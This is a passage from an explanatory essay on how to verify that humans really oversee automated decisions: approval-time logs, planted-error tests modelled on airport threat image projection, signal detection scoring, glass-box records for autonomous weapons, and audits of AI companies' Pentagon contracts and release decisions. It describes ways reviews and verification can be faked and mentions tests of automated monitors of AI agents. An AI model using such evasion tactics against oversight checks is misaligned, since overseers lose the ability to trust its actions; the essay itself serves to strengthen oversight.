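An alteration becomes evidence against understanding, because careful operators rarely need to alter anything, while operators who fake understanding would do it constantly, perhaps by trimming a minute off each cut. Very short approval times remain the most reliable evidence. If operators learn to wait, 12-second approvals might become five times rarer among those who don't understand. The auditor would see fewer of them, but each would still lower the probability that the operator understood to 0.13.

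Time is also hard to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed the hidden defect typed nothing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Counting keystrokes would therefore penalise a company's most thoughtful operators, but rewarding pauses would also reward people who were just taking a break. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that raters slowed down when they could earn a bonus, so pay can change how long people take whether or not they think any harder.

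Good design makes faking a review more work than doing the reading. A first choice made without the machine's help is hard to fake because the operator hasn't seen its answer yet. A question drawn at random from a large set is harder to prepare for than one that never changes. A call to the hospital leaves an entry in the telephone exchange's log, and the hospital can confirm what was discussed. The company can reduce the temptation to fake by using the logs to improve screens and staffing rather than to rank operators. These measures won't stop a determined faker, but most careless approval comes from haste, and a hurried operator won't spend ten minutes pretending to read.

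Reviewing the full evidence also adds to operators' workload. In the trial of approval screens by Hossain and colleagues, people rated their workload at 27 with the short description and at 43 or 44 with the two screens that gave the full evidence, which also took them at least twice as long to decide on. Requiring that effort for 200 requests a day would exhaust operators and lead them to approve by reflex again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. The grid company would get better evidence from ten full records a day than from 200 perfunctory ones.

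Operators may reasonably object to having every pause timed. Reading rates are lower for older people and for those reading in a second language, according to Brysbaert, so a log of reading times can reveal differences unrelated to diligence. A single minimum time would also be unfair, since the report takes six minutes to read at 300 words a minute and more than ten at 175. The company can meet much of the objection by limiting the routine record to whether the interval was long enough to be plausible, and by letting auditors, but not line managers, open the exact times after an incident. More intrusive sensors would add little. In the coding study, heart and breathing data did not distinguish the people who fixed defects from those who missed them, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

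Operators can also benefit from these records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its configuration indicates. It lists approval times, edits and what the reviewer could see among the evidence to collect. The same evidence could show that the company gave its operator thirty requests at once, a summary without the fuel figure and a refusal button that didn't work. She should therefore have her own signed copy in case the company loses its records.

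## Testing an operator's judgement over many decisions

A twelve-second signature or a specific written reason is evidence about one decision. One correct refusal may be luck, so measuring how often an operator catches bad requests requires comparing many of her decisions with the right answers. The result shows what she tends to do. An auditor can use it as a starting point, but it can't establish what she did in a particular case.

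### What an approval rate leaves open

The simplest measure is the approval rate, the share of the machine's outputs that a reviewer accepts, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British data regulator's audit guidance for AI, asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the machine, and why. A company can work out its approval rate from such a log in minutes.

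Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are wrong. A perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves the other 980, or 98%. A reviewer who refuses 20 requests at random has the same approval rate, but catches an average of 0.4 wrong requests and catches none about two times in three.

An auditor can learn more from an extreme approval rate, but only if they know from another source how often requests are wrong. If roughly 2% are wrong, an operator who has approved 1,000 in a row has let about 20 bad ones through. Without that knowledge, her record proves as little as the high approval rates of Claude Code users. A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret, because refusals may have doubled because operators became more careful or because the forecasts got worse.

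One way to check an operator's decisions is to wait until later events show which were right. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track the defects they later find in AI-generated work, along with whether a human had reviewed the work and how long each defect took to surface. A great advantage of this method is that it uses real errors. But work counts as sound if nobody finds its defects, and the errors that reviewers miss are probably the ones that others miss too. For precautionary power cuts, it may never become clear whether the decision was right.

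The company could instead ask a second expert to recheck a random sample of approvals. If 2% of approvals are wrong, the expert would have to recheck about 1,000 to find 20 wrong ones. Creating 20 bad requests and planting them among the real ones takes much less work.

### False threats at airport X-ray machines

Airports have tested security screeners this way for decades, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the software had inserted it. If so, the screener examines the same bag again without the inserted image.

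False threats are used to measure screeners' performance, but they also give screeners feedback and counter the tendency to miss rare targets. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022) explains that real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback on their work.

The best evidence on how well the scores work comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed four years of records from a European airport, with 1,199,838 inserted images and 728 screeners. The software inserted a false threat image into 2.9% of bags.

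They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They cite a common recommendation of at least 0.7 for a first impression, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for decisions that affect somebody's job. On average, a screener had to see 125 images in half a year for a reliability of 0.7 and 481 for 0.9. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 images, and no screener had seen that many.

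It took more images to tell screeners apart because their scores differed less as the average approached and passed 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. Those whose score on false images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it, so the scores predict performance on something closer to a real threat. An earlier study found this link in one set of data but not in another. Screeners scored higher on the false images than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on the images to detect 90% of actual threats.

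Whether a screener found the item in a covert test depended far more on the test's difficulty than on the screener's score. The odds of finding it were about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest.

### Planted errors in the oversight of AI

Few organisations have copied the method to check people who oversee AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for decisions that an AI company says only people may take, such as approving a large training run or deploying a model. The company would plant flawed proposals among those from its AI agents and report the share that staff overrode. A low share could indicate rubber-stamping. The proposal also has a precedent in medicine, where American regulators require clinical laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

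Apollo Research, where the proposal originated, has planted failures in records of agents' work to see what the automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who check the work after them. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command was similar, but it used paid testers, not staff guarding a live system.

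Regulators have only suggested such tests. The ICO lists "mystery shopping exercises", in which an organisation gives a reviewer deliberately misleading information, as one option for making sure that human review is meaningful, but it does not ask every organisation to run them.

Most experiments with planted errors now use language models as reviewers, because models are cheap to test. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model checked drafts that sometimes contained a planted wrong figure. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up more figures as the rate rose. The paper cautions that the test shows nothing directly about people. If operators behave similarly, though, the number of tests and what the company tells operators about that number will change how carefully they check, which is what the tests are supposed to measure.

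### Skill and willingness to refuse

An operator who refuses every request catches every planted error, so the catch rate alone is weak evidence of good judgement. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, also counts how often the operator refuses sound requests. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

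The theory assumes that each request gives the operator some impression of how wrong it looks. Sound requests vary around one average and wrong ones around a higher average, and the operator refuses whatever looks worse than a line she has drawn. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The line is her criterion, written c. Both follow from two proportions:

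d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong requests that the operator refuses, and F is the share of sound requests that she refuses. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64.

Suppose an operator, Anna, refuses 18 of 20 wrong requests and 5 of 100 sound ones. Her sensitivity is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. Ben refuses 1 of 20 wrong requests and 5 of 100 sound ones. Both rates are 5%, so his sensitivity is zero and his refusals are unrelated to whether a request is wrong. The table adds two more operators and shows each operator's approval rate in ordinary work, where 2% of requests are wrong.

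| Operator | Wrong requests refused | Sound requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 18 of 20 | 5 of 100 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 93.3% |
| Ben | 1 of 20 | 5 of 100 | 0 | 1.6 | 95.0% |
| Carla | 14 of 20 | 1 of 100 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 97.6% |
| David | 18 of 20 | 40 of 100 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 59.0% |

Anna and Carla are equally good at telling wrong requests from sound ones, but Carla needs more evidence before she refuses. Ben can't tell wrong requests from sound ones at all, and his approval rate falls between Anna's and Carla's. David catches as many errors as Anna because he is suspicious of every request.

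The remedies differ too. Ben needs better information or training, while Carla may only need an easier way to refuse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models as overseers, points out that a reviewer's accuracy can change because the reviewer gets better at telling cases apart or becomes more suspicious, and that these two causes have opposite implications for design.

These figures also show how much each operator's approval lowers the chance that a request is wrong. Out of 1,000 requests with 20 wrong, Anna approves 933, of which 2 are wrong, so her approval cuts the chance from 2% to about 0.2%. Ben approves 950, of which 19 are wrong, so after his approval the chance is still 2%.

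A strict criterion, under which the operator rarely refuses, can be the right one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common wrong requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 2% of requests are wrong and refusing a sound request is as bad as approving a wrong one, the best criterion for an operator with Anna's sensitivity catches only about 55% of wrong requests. If approving a wrong request is 49 times as bad, the best criterion is midway between the averages for sound and wrong requests, and she should catch about 93%. A company that complains about a low catch rate should first check whether it has made refusing too burdensome.

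The calculation needs records that many organisations don't keep. Buser and colleagues could not work out sensitivity because the airport's system gave them only total counts of rejected bags, and many of those rejections were for things like oversized bottles. The grid company would have to find out which of the refused requests were sound.

The measure also breaks down at the extremes. An operator who catches all 20 of 20 wrong requests has an infinite z(H). Analysts usually avoid this by counting half a miss, which would give her a sensitivity of about 3.6 if she also refused 5% of sound requests. Anna's 2.9 is much less exact than it looks, because she was tested on only 20 wrong requests. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, which puts her sensitivity between about 2.1 and 3.9 even if the proportion of sound requests she refused is exactly right.

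### How many tests are enough

If an operator catches all 20 planted errors, we can conclude at the usual 95% confidence only that she misses no more than about 14% of wrong requests. Someone who misses 14% has a 0.86 chance of catching each one, so she would catch all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

The general rule for n tests without a miss is that the highest miss rate m still consistent with the result satisfies

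(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

To exclude a miss rate of 1% or more, the company needs 299 tests without a miss. A single miss raises the requirement to 473. To exclude a miss rate of 0.1% or more, it needs 2,995 tests without a miss.

Whether that is practical depends on how many requests an operator sees. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, an operator who handles 200 requests a day would get about six tests a day and reach 299 in under two months. But most of those requests are voltage adjustments, and catching a wrong voltage adjustment is poor evidence that she would catch a wrong disconnection. If only ten requests a day would leave people without power, she would need more than a thousand working days to see 299 planted disconnections at the same rate. The company could plant them more often, but wrong disconnections would then be common in her work, which would make them easier to catch than in the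 job the tests are meant to represent.

The problem is worse at AI companies. According to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic read about 50 records of agents' activity a week. If one in twenty were a test, the whole team would need more than two years to reach 299 tests between them. Decisions to release a model come up perhaps a few times a year. Statistics of this kind are strongest for routine approvals, but the rules that require a human to decide mostly concern rare and serious cases.

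Pooling test results across operators gives a tighter upper limit on the group's miss rate than on any individual's. If ten operators each catch all 30 of their tests, the company has 300 tests without a miss and can exclude a group miss rate above about 1%. For any one operator, it can exclude only miss rates above about 10%. An auditor assessing a particular operator needs the 10% figure.

### Recognisable tests and unforeseen disasters

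The tests have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one airport judged about a third of the false images to be unrealistic. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests to overstate how much people catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A request to cut power is harder to fake than a picture of a knife, because it needs a consistent forecast, plausible switch settings and a reason that fits the weather.

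Careful operators are also the most likely to recognise a planted request, because they check things outside the console. If a planted request claims that the hospital has eight hours of fuel, an operator who phones the hospital will discover that something is wrong, and perhaps that it is a test. The fairest way to score these tests is to count any query or refusal before approval as a catch. Telling operators that tests exist, without saying when, does not harm the method, and the airport screeners knew about their tests.

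The tests also have to be harmless when an operator fails them. An airport can show the bag again, but the grid company would need a separate device between the console and the switches that identifies planted requests and stops them after approval. A fault in that device could let a false disconnection through or block a genuine one. An operator might also approve an alarming request because she assumes it's a test, or relax after finding one. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners may wrongly take a bag to be safe once the system reports that it contains no false threat, which is one reason they want airports to keep running covert tests.

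The company holds the list of right answers, so it could improve its figures by dropping the tests that operators failed. To prevent this, an auditor can have the company draw up the list in advance, add a long random number, hash the result and get an outside service to timestamp the hash. At the end of the month the company hands over the list, and the auditor checks that no tests have been removed.

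A harder limit is that somebody has to think of each test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers who use AI, distinguishes errors that are present in a document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a missing precedent. Nothing in the document points to an omission, so finding one means doing the work again. The company could plant requests that leave out the hospital's fuel, and probably would after the first accident, but it can't plant an omission that nobody has thought of yet. A perfect score on 299 known kinds of error therefore doesn't establish a detection rate for the catastrophic one, and the airport's results suggest that detection can fall steeply as cases get harder.

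Planted errors also measure only part of an overseer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes error detection as one of three ways oversight can be effective. Another is taking over when the system fails. An operator who is excellent at refusing bad requests may not know how to balance the grid by hand if the software stops.

Finally, a skilled operator can fail to pay attention to the decision in dispute. Suppose a strong test record leads the auditor to start with a 0.9 probability that she understands a given request, instead of the 0.6 used for an untested operator. She then signs a disconnection 12 seconds after the report opens, with no earlier briefing. With the illustrative numbers used for reading times, the probability falls to about 0.15. It would fall to 0.03 for an untested operator, so her record helps, but she still probably didn't understand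 what she approved.

The company can make test results more informative about a single decision by breaking them down by conditions such as queue length or hours into the shift. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, so an average over the whole day would overstate the reliability of an approval given at the end of the day. But splitting 299 tests across ten conditions leaves only about 30 for each.

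A poor record isn't conclusive either. If an operator has failed most of her tests, the auditor might start from a probability of 0.14. If she wrote a specific reason beside this approval, such as the one about the fuel tanker, the probability rises to about 0.65, and a call recorded in the hospital's own log would raise it further.

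## Records of human control that rivals could check

An auditor can plant false requests only if the organisation gives them access. A government that suspects a rival army of letting its weapons choose their own targets has no such access, and any logs the rival publishes are not independent evidence. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, observed that the debate over banning autonomous weapons had paid little attention to this problem. Doubts about verification can block a treaty, and were a major point of contention when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999.

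### Why inspecting the weapon isn't enough

Someone looking for a secret nuclear programme can search for large, unusual things such as halls of uranium centrifuges. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, writes that autonomy is mostly a matter of software, and sometimes only a setting on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely. The same drone can operate either way. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote that if a weapon already finds, tracks and ranks targets and waits only for a "go" signal, making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch.

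Rivals couldn't verify human control just by inspecting a weapon's software. Altmann argues that armed forces would consider such an inspection far too intrusive and, if they did allow one, could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) adds that even well-documented code is hard to interpret and a state could deliberately obscure it.

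A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible from outside. But Altmann counted around 40 countries with armed drones, and he doesn't expect them to give the drones up.

States could also manage without verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have no compliance measures, and states regularly respect them. But those weapons probably offered too little advantage to be worth the scandal. States would be much more tempted to use a drone that can keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link.

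Gubrud therefore proposed checking whether a person controlled each attack a state made. A state may be able to show this, but nobody can show that a weapon lacks a hidden autonomous mode.

### How the glass-box scheme works

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme relies on a small recording device at the operator's console, which they call a glass box because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study. It works in six steps:

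1. The console records the video and other data that the operator sees, a camera view of the console and the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. When the operator gives the order to attack, the glass box stores a hash of that record with the time of the order. The army keeps the record itself.
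3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the launch or shot. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time over the radio link to the box on the weapon, which stores a copy.
5. Inspectors from a treaty body periodically download the contents of both boxes and check that the boxes work and that nobody has installed them wrongly.
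6. Later, the body can ask for the original records of a particular attack, recompute the hashes and compare them.

Altmann expects disclosure to be delayed by months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the material no longer matters to the fighting. The body could check attacks chosen at random or ask about those that raise doubts.

Here is one invented attack under this scheme:

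| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:50 | The drone's camera shows a truck, which the software marks as a possible rocket launcher | Nothing yet |
| 10:15:10 | The operator selects the truck | Nothing yet |
| 10:16:40.0 | The operator gives the order to fire | Console: hash of the record since 10:14:50, and the time |
| 10:16:41.2 | The drone launches a missile | Drone: the time, and a hash of its own data |
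| 10:16:42.5 | The console's hash and time reach the drone | Drone: a copy of both |

Inspectors download the codes three weeks later. The following spring, a rival government claims that the truck was carrying flour and that the drone attacked on its own. The treaty body asks for the originals, and the hashes match, so nobody has altered the records since that morning. The order came 1.2 seconds before the launch. The drone's data show the same truck that the operator selected, and the operator had 90 seconds between selecting it and firing.

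If the drone had fired by itself and the operator had pressed the button two seconds later to cover for it, the recorded launch time would be earlier than the recorded press. This check needs accurate clocks, since a console clock running three seconds slow would hide the late press. The right order also doesn't prove that the press caused the launch. A drone could choose its own target and wait for any press, so the body has to compare the truck on the operator's screen with the one the drone hit.

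Step 4 shows that the drone and the console were in contact around the time of the attack. If an enemy jams the link just after a lawful launch, the copy will be missing, so a missing copy is only a reason to ask for the records.

Many drones now destroy themselves in the attack, along with any box they carry. For these, Altmann suggests that the weapon send its data to the control station beforehand, where the army's equipment would compute and store both hashes. The data would then survive the attack, but the evidence would be considerably weaker because both hashes would come from the same place.

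### What the records add to a signature

The treaty body would know far more about this operator than the auditor knew about the grid operator. It could see what information was on the screen and how long she had it, which a signature doesn't record, and it would have the names of two people to question. Someone could still lend a key, as at the unlocked console in the grid case, and Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. The camera makes lending a key riskier because the picture shows the hands of whoever used it.

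The scheme provides weaker evidence that operators have real alternatives to attacking. The order to attack triggers the record, so when an operator decides not to fire, the glass box records nothing and a treaty body can't see that the refusal worked. Altmann wants states to accept observers at military exercises. These observers could watch an operator call off an attack and see whether the drone obeys.

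None of this shows what the operator understood. The camera shows that someone was present and acted. If the software marks a truck and waits for a click, the army's video will show a person clicking, whether or not that person understood the decision.

Gubrud and Altmann knew this and wanted the treaty to set a standard for people as well as machines. A commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and would otherwise have to hold fire. Armies that already use software to find targets would routinely fail to meet that standard, so they are unlikely to agree to it.

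A strike in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran suggests why the requirements are so extensive. A missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report the view of the technology scholar Kevin Baker that old information led Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, to the school, which had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If he is right, a flawless glass-box record of the strike could have contained a named operator and commander and a proper order, and the strike would have passed as human-controlled. The record would still have been useful, because an investigator could have found the outdated entry on the screen and asked who was supposed to correct it.

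### How a state could cheat

The easiest way to cheat is to stage the human control. A soldier sits in view of the camera and presses the button whenever a light comes on, and every hash and time in the record is genuine. The 90 seconds in the example would help to expose this, because the video would show a soldier spending only two seconds on every target. But an army that expects to hand over its records can tell its soldiers to wait before pressing the button.

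A state could also film the operator's hands in advance and feed the film to the console. The glass box's timestamp wouldn't expose this, but the box could show a fresh random number on a small screen beside the controls, in the camera's view. An old film would then show the wrong number. The console's picture of the target is harder to fake, because the box on the weapon holds a hash of the image the drone captured.

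The army owns the cameras, the console and the wiring, and the glass box will seal whatever data they send it, even if the data is false. A trusted display, like those banks can use for payments, would help, and so would cameras that the treaty body installed itself. Nuclear inspectors use sealed cameras this way, but only in a few fixed buildings, whereas here the cameras would have to go in thousands of vehicles and shelters that move during a war.

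Random checks work well against a state that cheats in its records, but badly against one that leaves attacks unrecorded. Suppose that 5% of a state's recorded attacks had no real human control and that the body can always tell from the originals. The body then needs 59 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such attack. If staging fools the body half the time, it needs 119. But the body can't sample an attack by a drone whose glass box was missing or switched off, because that attack isn't in the records.

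Finding those attacks depends on outsiders. If a village is bombed at 10:16 on a known day, the treaty body can ask the suspected state which entry in its list matches the bombing. The state could name another attack from the same minute, but the video would then show the wrong place. The state could also deny that the drone was its own, and the glass boxes can't show whether that is true.

A state could also say that a shell destroyed the server holding its records, which in a war will sometimes be true. The treaty would have to decide who bears the consequences of the missing evidence, much as the Dutch courts had to decide between Uber and its drivers. Treating a missing record as a violation would make states that lose equipment in combat look guilty, but ignoring it would let a state with something to hide destroy its own records and blame the fighting.

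Secrecy need not be a large obstacle, because the army keeps the originals and a hash reveals nothing about a video. But each hash comes with a time, so a thief who stole the treaty body's database would learn how many attacks each unit carried out and when. Gubrud and Altmann therefore overstate the protection when they claim the thief would get only "strings of gibberish". They also say a state could reveal selected details of an attack. For others to verify those details, the state would have to hash the recordings of the operator's hands, the screen and the commands separately, as the grid company could with its documents. It could then show the operator at work without revealing how sharp the drone's camera is.

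Altmann says himself that the possibilities for cheating need systematic study, and that the glass boxes still need development and testing.

### Clues from the battlefield

Altmann names two signs that could justify a challenge, and a rival could observe both without the other side's cooperation. One is a reaction that seems too fast for a person. The other is a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could direct.

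If a drone's radio link has a delay of half a second each way, and an operator needs at least a quarter of a second to notice a target and press a button, the drone can't fire on the operator's command until about 1.25 seconds after the target appears. If it regularly fires after 0.4 seconds, the operator isn't triggering those shots in response to seeing the target. The drone's owner could reply that the operator had approved the attack earlier by ordering the drone to shoot the next vehicle to leave a certain garage. Several governments at the UN talks would accept that as human control.

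A state can hide the speed by programming the drone to wait, but it then loses much of the advantage of an autonomous weapon. Altmann thinks fast reactions matter mainly between roughly equal opponents. So reaction speed is most useful as a clue in a war between major powers, and least useful when a strong army attacks a weak one and does not need to react fast.

A law could make the clue clearer. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator without a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, so the rule would do little to improve the operator's judgement. But it would let rivals question any shot made within five seconds, not only those too fast for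 a human hand.

The number of drone groups per operator is a weaker sign. If ten operators appear to be directing 120 groups, each would have twelve to look after. But Kallenborn notes that drones following preprogrammed routes can produce the same ratio, and few people object to those. Groups that change course in response to the defenders are more suspicious.

Shot-down drones can also be evidence. Kallenborn thinks a drone that can't receive remote commands almost certainly operated autonomously, but that an AI chip proves little because a human may still have chosen the target. He also thinks the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence that a drone wasn't autonomous. That seems too confident, given his own example of hobbyists who built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

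Clues like these can support an accusation, but a state can't use them to clear itself, since slow reactions and small numbers are consistent with either kind of weapon. With glass-box records, an honest state can answer a false charge by producing a video whose hash it lodged months before the accusation.

Until a binding agreement exists, Altmann suggests, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure. In 2024 he thought states could still ban autonomous weapons because their armies didn't yet depend on them, but he warned that this might change within a few years. On 30 September 2026 the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

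### Contracts between AI companies and the Pentagon

Private companies supply some of the AI that armies use, and their contracts could be one way to let outsiders check a promise of human control. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, many of them heavily redacted. The news site The Intercept had to sue the government to get the documents.

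Even then, outsiders couldn't be sure what the parties had signed. The Intercept (2026) published a document containing a request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had never agreed to the phrase. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, a Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document and later withdrew the confirmation, and OpenAI didn't release the full contract. A hash of the signed contract, published on the day of signing, would let anyone who later obtained a complete copy check whether it matched.

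OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some of the agreement's terms, including a clause that bars the military from using OpenAI's system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The protection is therefore only as strong as those rules. The main one, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it's debatable whether that amounts to requiring human control.

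The rules can also change. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. OpenAI says its contract holds the military to the standards in force at signing. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue from Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on contract law that OpenAI's claim appears to be wrong. The contract's published wording gives them some support, because it mentions the directive's date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date.

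OpenAI also relies on checking how its models are used. It runs them only in the cloud, behind safety software that it controls, and has its own security-cleared staff involved. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. In principle this is a useful second record, held by someone other than the army, like the box on the drone. OpenAI might see a request at 14:02 to rank 200 possible targets, and the model's answer, but it would probably not see whether an officer studied the list or passed it straight to the drones.

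OpenAI argues that a cloud service can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the weapon itself. That is less reassuring if a cloud model can choose targets for a simple drone to fly to. OpenAI is also a supplier with classified access rather than an outsider, and its stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract.

Using that remedy could be expensive. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose unless there were limits on mass surveillance and on killing without human involvement. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that the Pentagon then labeled the company a security risk and that its $200 million contract collapsed, although a federal judge later called the treatment retaliation.

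Google's classified agreement gives outsiders still less to check. The Next Web quotes a line stating that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* summarises reporting that Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A rival could learn from this only that both parties had agreed on wording about oversight.

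Government rules may eventually produce better records than the contracts do. Pentagon guidance on software, in force since 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. Approved AI services for the department's own software must let "designated authorities" audit and monitor their use. These rules give government investigators a lot of useful evidence, but they don't help anyone the government hasn't designated.

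Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft law that comes closer to the glass box. Covered weapons would have to keep records of "target selection data and logic", and a repository would collect failures and near misses. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct why the software proposed a school as a target. They would reveal little about the person who agreed, unless the military also recorded what was on the operator's screen and how long the operator spent on it. The requirement isn't law yet. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the House and Senate are still negotiating the final version of the annual defence bill.

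### Outside audits of AI companies

People are also supposed to make some decisions at AI companies, such as whether to release a model, and a competitor has the same reason as a rival army to doubt that they do. In October 2026 OpenAI wrote to California's governor in support of mandatory "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An annual audit could range from reading the company's policies to examining individual approvals, and only examining approvals would test whether people were making the decisions.

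The glass-box idea should be easier to apply here than in war, because no one is jamming the link, the consoles are in offices, and there are few such decisions each year. Each time someone approved or refused a release, the company would give an outside party a hash of the documents that person had, the times and the reasons. At the end of the year, the auditor would ask for all the originals or a random selection, and question the people involved. The flawed proposals that Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant could go into the same list of hashes.

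The competitor would still have to trust the auditor about what the records contain, but it could check the list against public events. If a company released a model in May and its list contains no approval before the release, a competitor could ask why without seeing the records.
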